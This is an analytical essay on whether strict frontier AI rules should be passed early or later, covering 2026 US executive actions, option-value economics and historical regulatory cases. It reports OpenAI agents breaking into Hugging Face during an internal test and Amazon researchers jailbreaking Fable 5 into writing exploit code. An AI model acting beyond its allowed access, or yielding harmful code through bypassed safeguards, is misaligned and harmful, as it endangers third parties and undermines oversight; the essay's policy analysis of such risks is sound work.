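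The companies' power may eventually make strict rules impossible to pass. So far, though, the laws have become stricter as the companies have become richer, from a veto in California in 2024 to an audit requirement in Illinois in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic may have supported the audit requirement because it was easy for them to meet. A law that blocked a major release would be a harder test of their influence.

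The most worrying possibility is AI that speeds up AI research. If each generation of models builds the next one faster, *W* gets shorter while legislatures work at the same speed. In the extreme case, AI systems would improve beyond anyone's ability to supervise them before a law took effect, and no later law could help. The evidence for the acceleration comes mostly from company reports, and the extreme case is a prediction.

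Acting earlier would not necessarily have helped with this. Amodei, who now wants to slow AI development, thinks the pause some people demanded in 2023 made little sense. The models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act independently, so researchers could not have learned much by studying them. He thinks an extra year or two would be far more useful now. But his argument is about slowing development, and a government could have hired testers in 2023 without slowing anyone down.

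### The warning of October 2024

The argument against delay is partly a forecast. In an early version from the end of October 2024, Anthropic wrote that the chance to prevent risks was disappearing, so governments should "urgently take action on AI policy in the next eighteen months", a period that ended in April 2026.

| What Anthropic wrote in October 2024 | Position at the end of April 2026 |
|---|---|
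| The next generation of models would be even more effective at hacking tasks, because they could plan over many steps | Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network |
| Models added relatively little to existing tools for biological and similar weapons, but this was growing rapidly | Models clearly helped novices with biology on a computer, but a trial had found no significant benefit in the laboratory |
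| A federal law would be best but might come too late, so states should act as a backstop | Congress had passed no such law; California's was in force and New York's was to follow |
| Delay might lead to "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" | This had not happened yet |

Anthropic warned in 2023 that AI models might pose real risks in cybersecurity and biology within two to three years. It was right about cybersecurity, where Mythos Preview arrived within that period, but the biology warning remains unproven. A company that trains frontier models can see new capabilities before outsiders do, so its forecasts deserve some weight, although in this case Anthropic itself built the model that fulfilled its forecast.

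Events gave less support to the claim that the window for action was closing. Anthropic gave no criterion for when it would be too late, and no opportunity to regulate obviously ended in April 2026. Just Security noted that month that federal bills on frontier AI had repeatedly stalled in committee. Yet Illinois passed its law soon afterwards, the EU began enforcing its own in August, and Congress received more ambitious bills than before. The deadline passed without the action Anthropic wanted, but these later steps suggest that governments could still act.

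### Forecasts that disagree

Forecasts by people who follow AI closely still differ by more than a decade. Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his AI forecast the same month, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

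Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In a debate Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040.

If a legislature starts work in December 2026 and takes 44 months, as the EU did after ChatGPT, its law will become enforceable in August 2030. By then, Christiano's three years will be over and Patel's AI will have matched the experts, or very nearly. On Erdil's median forecast, the law would have about a decade to spare, but even Erdil leaves a one-in-five chance of an intelligence explosion before the law is enforceable. That chance can be uncomfortable even for someone who doesn't believe the shortest forecasts. An intelligence explosion would not necessarily be a disaster, so the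 chance that one causes a disaster before the law is enforceable is smaller than one in five.

If the legislature works at California's pace instead, the law takes effect at the end of 2027, before most of these dates. So how soon the legislature must start depends heavily on what it intends to pass. Patel's change of mind is also a reason to be cautious about any law tied to one timetable, because a well-informed observer who moves a forecast by several years within one year could later move it back.

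### How Washington acted without a statute

Governments can shorten *R* by acting without the legislature, and the American government did so in 2026. It started with fewer formal tools than it had in early 2025. President Trump had revoked President Biden's 2023 order, under which developers reported their largest training runs. In May 2025 his officials also rescinded a rule that would have put model weights under export control, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog.

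After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the White House drafted an executive order. It invited AI executives to a signing in late May, then abruptly postponed the event (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The draft offered the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners, while some in the industry wanted 14 (BGR Group, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). On 2 June, Trump signed a version that offered 30 days.

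The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), mainly concerns AI models' ability to hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers to submit these models for review. The order states that it authorizes no mandatory licensing or preclearance.

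On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few partners working on computer security. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either one, including foreigners in America and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter contained no specific details of the security concern.

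The concern came from Amazon, whose researchers got around Fable's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The parties disagree about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports David Sacks's claim that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws. In its later tests, every model it tried, including some much weaker ones, could reproduce the exploit. The government has not published evidence that would settle the disagreement.

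The legal basis was also unclear. Rozenshtein thinks the Commerce Department probably used the export regulations, which let it impose a licence requirement on a company immediately by letter, without the usual period for public comment. It had used such letters for advanced chips, but this was the first time a government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Rozenshtein found the legal theory plausible for model weights but much less certain for people who use a model over the internet. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access because the law had not traditionally covered it.

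Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless programming requests. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), Bove called the result a fragile truce.

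On 26 June, without waiting for a similar letter, OpenAI followed a government request to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It objected that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after the action against Anthropic, no developer could treat such a request as voluntary. The think tank opposes the administration, but the Foundation for American Innovation, which is politically much closer to the administration, reached almost the same conclusion in its June essay *What Should Be Done* (2026).

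The White House presented the review framework to the leading companies on 4 August, close to the deadline, and did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and present national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said that it defined neither term. It does not seem to cover open-weight models. During the review, the company would have to hold the model in a high-security environment and limit its employees' access.

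In a 9 September letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), groups that rarely agree, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the framework. It was still secret in October, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions*. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release details.

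### Whether fast action can replace early rules

These events support the case for waiting in one way, because the government acted quickly without a statute. It issued an executive order 56 days after Mythos Preview, withdrew Fable 5 three days after its release, and held back GPT-5.6 for 12 days. *R* was very short compared with the years a statute takes.

They also look a lot like the "knee-jerk regulation" that Anthropic warned of in 2024, and they were imposed on Anthropic itself. The government stopped a product used around the world, and its letter didn't explain why. It also excluded foreign nationals, including some of the people best able to fix the problem. Anthropic wrote that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing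 system and suggested that the real motive was the administration's feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude.

Delay does not explain all of this. The administration had discarded the reporting order and the rule on weights, and it chose to keep the framework secret. A hostile official could also misuse a statute. But a law granting a power to block would normally require written reasons and let the company challenge the decision in court, and Anthropic wanted both. Acting late makes a blunt response more likely, because officials must use whatever law already exists, and export law was written for goods and technical information crossing borders.

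Acting quickly also achieved less than it seems to have. If Anthropic's tests are right, the government moved fast against a jailbreak that gave attackers almost nothing new. A few weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. The June order did nothing to prevent this, because it offered the government a look at a model before the developer shared it with outside partners, and the danger arose earlier than that. The officials who drafted the order knew about Mythos's hacking ability and wrote rules to address it.

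Emergency action worked only because the models ran on computers that American companies controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 on 9 June, the letter of 12 June would have been useless, and the same is true of any model published in China. A government can wait longer to act on closed models, since it can still switch them off, but for open-weight models *W* can end on the day of release, which makes even a three-day response too slow.

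Finally, the government acted quickly partly because federal agencies had already worked with Anthropic on testing for nearly two years. When the dispute over Fable began, the Commerce Department had people who could examine Fable's safeguards, but it had no published procedure for using their findings. Congress could write a procedure that sets out who decides, on what evidence, how fast, and with what appeal, before it settles which tests a model must pass.

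## When waiting for more knowledge is the better choice

Most people who want to postpone strict rules think that a law written later, with more knowledge, would be better. They do not claim that AI is harmless.

### What defenders of waiting have argued

Dean Ball opposed California's SB 1047 in a 2024 Hyperdimensional essay. The bill would not have applied to any model available to the public at the time. Ball wanted to wait for evidence of catastrophic danger because he expected this to produce a better-aimed law, preferably a federal one. He said he would not necessarily be shocked if the evidence came soon. But AI research had stalled after earlier breakthroughs, and he thought hunches, including his own, could not justify an expensive public policy. He also feared that a law based on speculation would set a precedent for other new technologies.

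The essay's argument relied partly on developers controlling their closed models. Ball expected them to monitor customers' use and cut off abusers. That was a reasonable expectation about customer misuse, but it overlooked accidents in developers' own tests, such as the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Ball's position has changed with the evidence, and he supported SB 53 in 2025 after a new generation of "reasoning" models impressed him. According to *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*, a summary of his 80,000 Hours interview, he accepted transparency rules and whistleblower protection because they would help in almost any future. He wanted much greater certainty before imposing anything more speculative on millions of people. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier laws should cover large developers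 rather than particular models.

By May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Ball thought the government was doing too little. In *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren’t Doing Nearly Enough* (Ball 2026), a New York Times essay written with a former official from the other party, he described the national security risks as immediate and complained that "Washington lacks urgency." He has also joined OpenAI (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*), so he now has a stake in the rules. Still, he said what evidence he was waiting for and asked for more action when some of it arrived, which is roughly how someone should behave if their objection really is about timing.

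The technology investor Elad Gil made a broader case for waiting in *AI Regulation*, published in September 2023, about nine months after ChatGPT's release. Gil thought nobody had shown that AI made the feared harms more common, and he wanted the technology to mature before governments reconsidered regulating it. He made exceptions for export controls on advanced chip technology and for confidential incident reporting. Much of his essay argues that regulation protects established companies and drives industries abroad, objections that would apply whenever a law was passed.

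Gil called himself a short-term optimist and a long-term "doomer", and wrote that governments should regulate AI once it poses an actual existential risk. Waiting that long is dangerous, because the law would have to work on the day legislators proposed it. Incident reporting might give some earlier warning. Gil does not seem to have published another essay on regulation, so it is unclear whether the events of 2026 changed his mind. His profile in *The AI Frontier and How to Spot Billion-Dollar Companies Before Everyone Else* (2026) lists OpenAI among the companies he has invested in or advised.

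Former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky thinks governments are rushing to regulate AI before they fully understand it, a view he discusses in a July conversation on the website of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026, *Steven Sinofsky*). But developers do not fully understand their own models, so a government that waited for full understanding might never act.

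### What it is worth to keep a choice open

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the general argument for waiting in 1974, and Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. People can develop it later if they preserve it now, but they cannot restore it once they have developed it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dam would be worth 10 but would destroy a valley that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 18. The valley's average value is 9, so on these numbers alone building the dam is better. Now suppose that researchers will discover the valley's true value within a year, and that waiting a year loses 1 of value. Half the time the valley turns out to be worthless, and people build the dam and gain 10. The other half of the time, they keep a valley worth 18. The average is 14, or 13 after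 subtracting the loss from waiting, compared with 10 for building at once.

The gain in this example comes from choosing after the facts are known, and it doesn't depend on anyone being averse to risk. Arrow and Fisher called this kind of benefit quasi-option value. *Metis AI* (2026), a paper about the digital tasks that resist automation, points out that an ordinary calculation misses this value because it treats a commitment that unfolds over time as a single decision.

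The argument for waiting holds only if people will learn more in the meantime and one choice is harder to undo than the other. Delay would be a pure loss if they learned nothing from it. And if people could, for example, remove a dam and restore the valley for free, they could build it at once and change their minds later.

Both sides of the AI dispute can use this argument. For Ball, the strict law is like the dam, because a legislature that passes it may be unable to repeal it. Supporters of early rules can apply the same reasoning to a dangerous model whose weights anyone can copy, because they fear it would do irreversible harm.

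Climate economists face a similar problem, since greenhouse gas emissions and investments in clean energy are both hard to reverse. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), a text on computational economics, waiting can be best if scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly, but acting early is better if they learn slowly and a tipping point may be near. Studies with realistic numbers typically favour acting early. But climate economists have decades of measurements for their models, and nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes.

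*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies should adopt AI, repeats a warning from the management literature that waiting does not always preserve an option. The person waiting must have a credible right to act later, limited losses in the meantime, and a real decision to make when the time comes. A legislature always has the legal right to pass a law later, but it may lack the votes, and the losses in the meantime are not limited if the danger is a pandemic.

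### A worked example

A small model can show how the two kinds of irreversibility compete. A government decides whether to adopt a strict rule now or wait. There are two periods, and everyone learns after the first whether the danger is real. Five invented numbers describe the situation:

- *C* is what the rule costs in each period.
- *L* is the harm that the rule prevents in each period if the danger is real.
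- *p* is the chance that the danger is real.
- *q* is the chance that, if the government waits and turns out to need a law, the law arrives in time for the second period.
- *s* is the chance that the government cannot repeal a rule it turns out not to need.

If the government acts now, it pays *C* in the first period and prevents harm worth *pL* on average. In the second period it keeps the rule if the danger is real, for a net gain of *L* − *C*. If the danger is not real, it tries to repeal the rule and fails with probability *s*, which costs it another *C*. If the government waits, it gains nothing in the first period, and it gains *L* − *C* in the second only if the danger is real and the law arrives in time. Comparing the two totals, acting now is better when

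*pL* + *p*(1 − *q*)(*L* − *C*) > *C*[1 + *s*(1 − *p*)]

The first term on the left is the harm the rule prevents in the first period. The second is the benefit of already having a law in the cases where a later one would have missed its deadline. On the right, the 1 is the rule's cost in the first period, and *s*(1 − *p*) is the expected cost of being stuck with an unneeded rule.

Consider three cases in which the danger is the same, with *C* = 2, *L* = 15 and *p* = 0.1. If a late law is certain to arrive (*q* = 1) and an unneeded rule is certain to be repealed (*s* = 0), the left side is 1.5 and the right side is 2, so the government should wait. If the late law has only a 40% chance of arriving, the left side rises to 2.28 and the government should act now. If there is also a 50% chance that the government can't repeal an unneeded rule, the right side rises to 2.9 and waiting is better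 again.

The table shows how likely the danger must be before acting now is the better choice, with the same *C* and *L*.

| | Unneeded rule always repealed | Repealed half the time | Never repealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed law certain to arrive in time | 13.3% | 18.8% | 23.5% |
| 40% chance of arriving | 8.8% | 12.6% | 16.1% |
| No chance of arriving | 7.1% | 10.3% | 13.3% |

The figure is 13.3% both when the government can correct either mistake and when it can correct neither. It equals *C* divided by *L*, the same result as ignoring option value would give. So irreversibility favours waiting only if a bad rule is harder to correct than a missing one.

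Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the danger is real should act now in every cell of the table, and someone who puts the chance at 2% should always wait. The timing dispute matters for people whose estimates fall in between. If the rule prevented 200 units of harm per period instead of 15, the thresholds for acting now would fall to between about 0.5% and 2%.

The example overstates the case for early rules because it assumes that they work. Suppose a rule written today has a 50% chance of targeting the right danger, and legislators correct it after the first period. The first term on the left halves to 0.75. With *q* at 0.4 and *s* at 0, the total falls from 2.28 to 1.53, and waiting is the better choice. This is the strongest part of Ball's argument, and it does not depend on the danger being small.

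### Paying to learn

In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a company that is unsure about a new AI system can buy it, wait, or pay for a small trial. The trial teaches the company things about its own business that it would not learn by waiting for the technology to improve.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose something similar for governments. They oppose strict rules for now because governments have a poor record of predicting technology and regulations are hard to change. But they also think that recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and designing flexible legal powers takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable would probably be too late. They therefore want governments to spend almost unlimited money on preparation while placing only negligible burdens on companies.

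In the worked example, with *q* at 0.4 and *s* at 0, waiting is worth 0.52 on average and acting now is worth 0.8. If the government could raise *q* to 0.9 by spending 0.2 on preparation in the first period, preparing would be worth 0.97. But preparation prevents no harm in the first period, so if the chance that the danger is real were 20% instead of 10%, acting now would be worth 3.6 and preparing only 2.14.

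Winter and Bullock admit that preparation may no longer be enough if transformative AI is close and serious risks are appearing. Their proposal separates regulation from preparation too sharply. A flexible legal power that a government can use as soon as it sees a danger is already a strict rule in reserve. An official could misuse it, and companies would have to plan around it. Staff, secure laboratories and access to information raise fewer such worries, so those parts of the proposal are easier to support.

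### Models of when to hold the technology back

Economists have published several more serious models of timing, but nearly all of them are about when to use a technology, not when to pass a law. "Waiting" in these models means holding AI back. Companies will not do that on their own if they bear only part of the damage, so waiting in this sense would usually require strict rules now, and Ball's argument for postponing a law can end up supporting one.

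Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. In their numerical example, the new technology has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors that had switched would then be unable to switch back, and each sector still using the technology would suffer damage of one to five times its output. The best policy in this example is to adopt the technology slowly, reaching every sector after about 40 years.

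If the new technology improves even faster, adoption should, surprisingly, take longer, almost 60 years in the example. This is because a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and because getting enormous benefits a few years later makes relatively little difference. In sectors where the damage from a disaster would be smaller than the benefits, faster improvement means adoption should be faster too.

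Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that none is coming. In the example, the estimated chance that a disaster is coming falls from 20% to about 13% after ten years and 8% after twenty. Acemoglu and Lensman assume for simplicity that this estimate falls at the same speed whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do, and they say that their results could change without this assumption. According to Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Joshua Gans found that faster adoption was generally better when people learn by using the technology.

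In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a regulator who discovers some dangers only as a company scales up the technology and others only as time passes. The company may know more than the regulator and care less about the harm. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, capping how far the technology can scale in each period and revising the cap as evidence arrives. A company that goes slower than the cap keeps the option of stopping, which also benefits the rest of society.

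The regulator can set the first cap without knowing the final answer, which weakens the case for postponing every rule. But it must be able to measure how far the technology has scaled and enforce the cap. Training compute is the obvious measure for AI, though an imperfect one.

A regulator can also learn from a trial before deciding on a release. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that the best policy has two stages. The regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or require restricted experiments, such as beta tests and attempts to make the system misbehave. It then uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. Taxing developers for expected harm does not work as well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot see what each of them believes.

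The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is much less patient. His model counts only the interests of people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average, but he assumes superintelligence could extend this to around 1,400 years through better medicine. Even if launching it had a 97% chance of killing everyone, the 3% chance of survival would give people an average of 42 more years, slightly more than they have now.

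That comparison is between launching at once and never launching. When delay makes AI safer, Bostrom finds that waiting is often worthwhile, though usually for less than ten years. Roughly, another year is worthwhile if it increases the chance of a successful launch by more than one part in forty, because about one person in forty would die during that year. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, a gain of one part in ten, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. After about nine years, the risk has fallen to 20%, and another year raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%, a gain of one part in forty that only just balances the deaths.

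In many versions of Bostrom's model, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the actual system. When he adds safety tests to the model, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to continue working on it if it keeps failing. The tests mostly cannot distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, and they help only if the people in charge let the results change their decision. A company racing its rivals might ignore the results, which is an argument for giving someone else the power to block the launch.

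Bostrom says that his results do not imply particular policies. He leaves future generations out of the model, and he cites earlier work showing that very long delays can be best when they are counted. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads the paper as mostly favouring speed and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom also lists ways that a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause later, when pausing would have helped. In the worked example, a mistaken early rule could therefore lower the chance of getting a needed one in time.

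In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) studies a regulator that must write its rules before anyone knows how productive safety research is. The regulator wants to keep the chance of catastrophe below roughly 1% a month. It also wants to delay each advance by no more than 12 months, so that a foreign rival cannot take the lead. In Gan's scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed, so the regulator can let it take at most 30.

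Without new safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the monthly limit allows. If the company devoted all its computing power to safety, researchers could halve the danger every 2.9 months. They would need nearly six halvings, which would take at least 17.2 of the available 30 months. No rule would therefore let the regulator keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

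Gan's solution is for the company to do safety research first and then develop the model at the original pace. Because its computing power keeps growing, a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computers for work that would have taken half of them a year earlier. It can use much of the rest for safety. If the regulator has to allow for safety research being barely productive enough for the plan to work, customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services under one version of the plan. If the regulator knows that safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, they lose 4.1% under the version with the smallest loss. The difference gives some idea of the value of better knowledge.

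However, a government might not lose much by acting before it has that knowledge. Gan also tested rules that set fixed shares of computing power for research, safety and customers. Choosing the shares before learning how safety research works made outcomes only slightly worse, unless the safety work also made AI more capable. Early safety research also protects against the dangers of every later AI model, so postponing it wastes some of its value. These results come from the same illustrative scenario as Gan's model of racing developers, so they are not measurements.

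### What the models leave open

A model can show how a decision depends on the probability of disaster, but that probability has to be estimated separately. Acemoglu and Lensman started from a survey of AI experts whose median estimate of existential risk was about 10%, then doubled it to include lesser disasters. Bostrom used values from 1% to 99%. In the worked example, the choice between acting and waiting changes somewhere between 7% and 24%, and credible estimates fall on both sides of that range.

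There is a little more evidence about whether governments can correct their mistakes. President Trump revoked President Biden's reporting order within days of taking office, and the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI. These cases prove little about repealing a statute that has operated for years and that companies and officials have organized their work around. An expiry clause would reduce the risk of being stuck with such a rule. The chance that a needed law arrives in time is harder to estimate, because it depends on both the legislature and how fast AI advances.

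The most doubtful assumption behind waiting is that knowledge will accumulate without deliberate effort and without harm. UK AISI learned a lot about Mythos Preview's hacking ability by testing it on simulated networks, where it could not hurt anyone. But OpenAI and Hugging Face learned about runaway agents from a real break-in. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society becomes confident slowly, and only a disaster can settle the matter sooner.

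A year without a disaster does not necessarily make the next year safer, because each new frontier model can do things that earlier ones could not. Nobody built a biological weapon with the models of 2025, but that is very weak evidence about whether someone could build one with the models of 2027. Lowering the estimated risk after each such year would make sense if the danger stayed the same, since surviving another year would then be evidence against it.

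Waiting is easiest to defend when someone is already running a harmless study that could change the decision. For biological weapons, that study would be a larger version of the 2025 laboratory trial, repeated using current models. If nobody funds it, a legislature that waits a year will know little more about that danger than it does today, unless there is an attack.

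## Earlier technologies that were regulated early or late

Supporters of strict AI rules often compare AI with medicines or cigarettes, which governments regulated effectively only after many people had died. Opponents cite nuclear power, which they say regulation made unaffordable, and the internet, which grew quickly under light rules. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called in October 2026 for an AI approval process like the American one for drugs. The same month, *FDR's lesson for AI regulation* (Gruver, 2026) compared AI companies with the largely unregulated financial industry of the 1930s.

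### Drug laws that followed disasters

In 1937 American law did not require companies to test new drugs for safety. The S.E. Massengill Company wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections, so its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. The mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children with sore throats, as Ballentine (1981) recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because the label called it an "elixir", which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol.

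A bill to replace the old drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to an FDA history. President Roosevelt signed it in June 1938, about eight months after doctors reported the first deaths. The law required companies to submit a new drug to the FDA before selling it, but they could go ahead if the agency did not object within 60 days.

The next disaster was thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women took for morning sickness. More than 10,000 babies were born with severe physical abnormalities, according to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), which cites the case as an argument for regulating AI. The drug never went on sale in America because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve it.

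Kelsey could hold back thalidomide without knowing that it caused birth defects, because the company had to show that its drug was safe and its evidence was mostly anecdotal (FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*). This is a good reply to the timing objection, because it shows that a rule can stop a danger nobody has identified yet. But Kelsey knew what adequate evidence would look like, and a few simple animal tests would have shown that Elixir Sulfanilamide, sold in 1937, was poisonous. No comparable test can show that an AI model will stay under control.

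The 1938 law also let companies distribute drugs for trials before approval. While the thalidomide application was pending, the company gave more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients in trials, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Seventeen of those patients later reported having babies with deformities. An AI law that applied only when a model went on sale would similarly fail to cover internal tests.

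Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on drugs since 1959, mainly about prices and misleading advertisements. His bill was losing momentum until he told the press about thalidomide in July 1962. Congress passed it unanimously that October, with new safety provisions that the FDA had drafted. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and get FDA approval before selling it.

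Drug law gives some support to waiting, because Congress acted within months both times. But Congress already had a bill to work from and an agency to enforce it, and both had taken years to create. The 1937 disaster was also small enough for the country to learn from it and prevent a bigger one. Anyone who expects AI law to develop the same way has to assume that the first catastrophe will also be small.

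The stricter law also had drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 amendments had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Other economists blamed the law for only part of the decline, since drug research became less productive in Britain as well. These drawbacks are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients whom an undeveloped drug would have saved.

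### Tobacco and the years after the first warning

By the early 1950s several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. The first American rule, in 1966, required only a warning on each packet that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". In 1998 the four largest cigarette companies settled lawsuits with the states for an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. The FDA did not gain broad power over tobacco until 2009, more than half a century after the early studies.

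Little of this delay was due to ignorance of the danger. In the review that California's governor commissioned, Bommasani and colleagues describe how tobacco companies confirmed the danger in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Companies also lobbied against stronger warnings, such as a skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota, and a weak federal law overrode state efforts to go further. Waiting for better evidence did not help much while the companies controlled much of that evidence.

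Like tobacco companies, frontier developers know more about their products than anyone else does. But they publish much more about the dangers than tobacco companies did, as some commenters on a draft of the California review pointed out. The harm from smoking also builds up over decades, so even a very late rule protects a great many people, which may not be true of a late AI rule.

### How the cases of late action were chosen

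The best-known collection of such histories is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. The first volume covers hazards from 1896 to 2000, including asbestos. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, warned about asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last type in use until 1999.

Every case study in the first volume was a "false negative", a real danger that nobody acted on despite an early warning. The editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable. The second volume included five stories in which a quick response to a warning did some good, according to PreventionWeb.

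These histories help explain why officials ignore good warnings, but they cannot show how often warnings are good. Estimating that would require a fair sample of all four outcomes in this table.

| | The danger was real | The danger was not real |
|---|---|---|
| Governments acted | Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | Saccharin |
| Governments did not act in time | Tobacco, asbestos | Coffee as a cause of pancreatic cancer |

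The first volume drew all its cases from the lower left. Someone who studied only the lower right would find many false alarms and might conclude that governments should ignore warnings.

### The search for false alarms

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner looked for cases of needless regulation. They searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had described that way, most of them from a handful of books and articles critical of environmental and health scares.

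The study counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected danger and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the danger did not exist. Four of the 88 cases met this standard. The full list breaks down as follows.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| The danger was real | 28 | Acid rain |
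| No government regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk would have created another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The most harmful of the four was an American vaccination campaign. In early 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected twelve soldiers in New Jersey, one of whom died. It resembled the strain behind the 1918 pandemic, so President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, but no pandemic followed. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the campaign because of a rare neurological disease, which had struck 107 people and killed six by mid-December.

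One member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. This would have let the government decide later whether to vaccinate, much like preparing AI testers and legal powers before using them. The head of the disease agency and some colleagues reportedly rejected the idea because distributing the vaccine would take too long once people were falling ill. Storing the vaccine would have been better in 1976, but it could have been disastrous if the flu had returned.

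Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with ignored dangers and that fear of them is misplaced. Their count of four false alarms in 88 cases only weakly supports this. They tested the favourite examples of people who dislike regulation, not a sample of all precautionary rules, so they did not measure how often such rules are needless. They also did not count any of the 32 unsettled cases as false alarms. If half of those turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms could be as high as 20.

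Some of the verdicts can also be challenged. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the study for labelling risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating deliberately cautious official assumptions as true values. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

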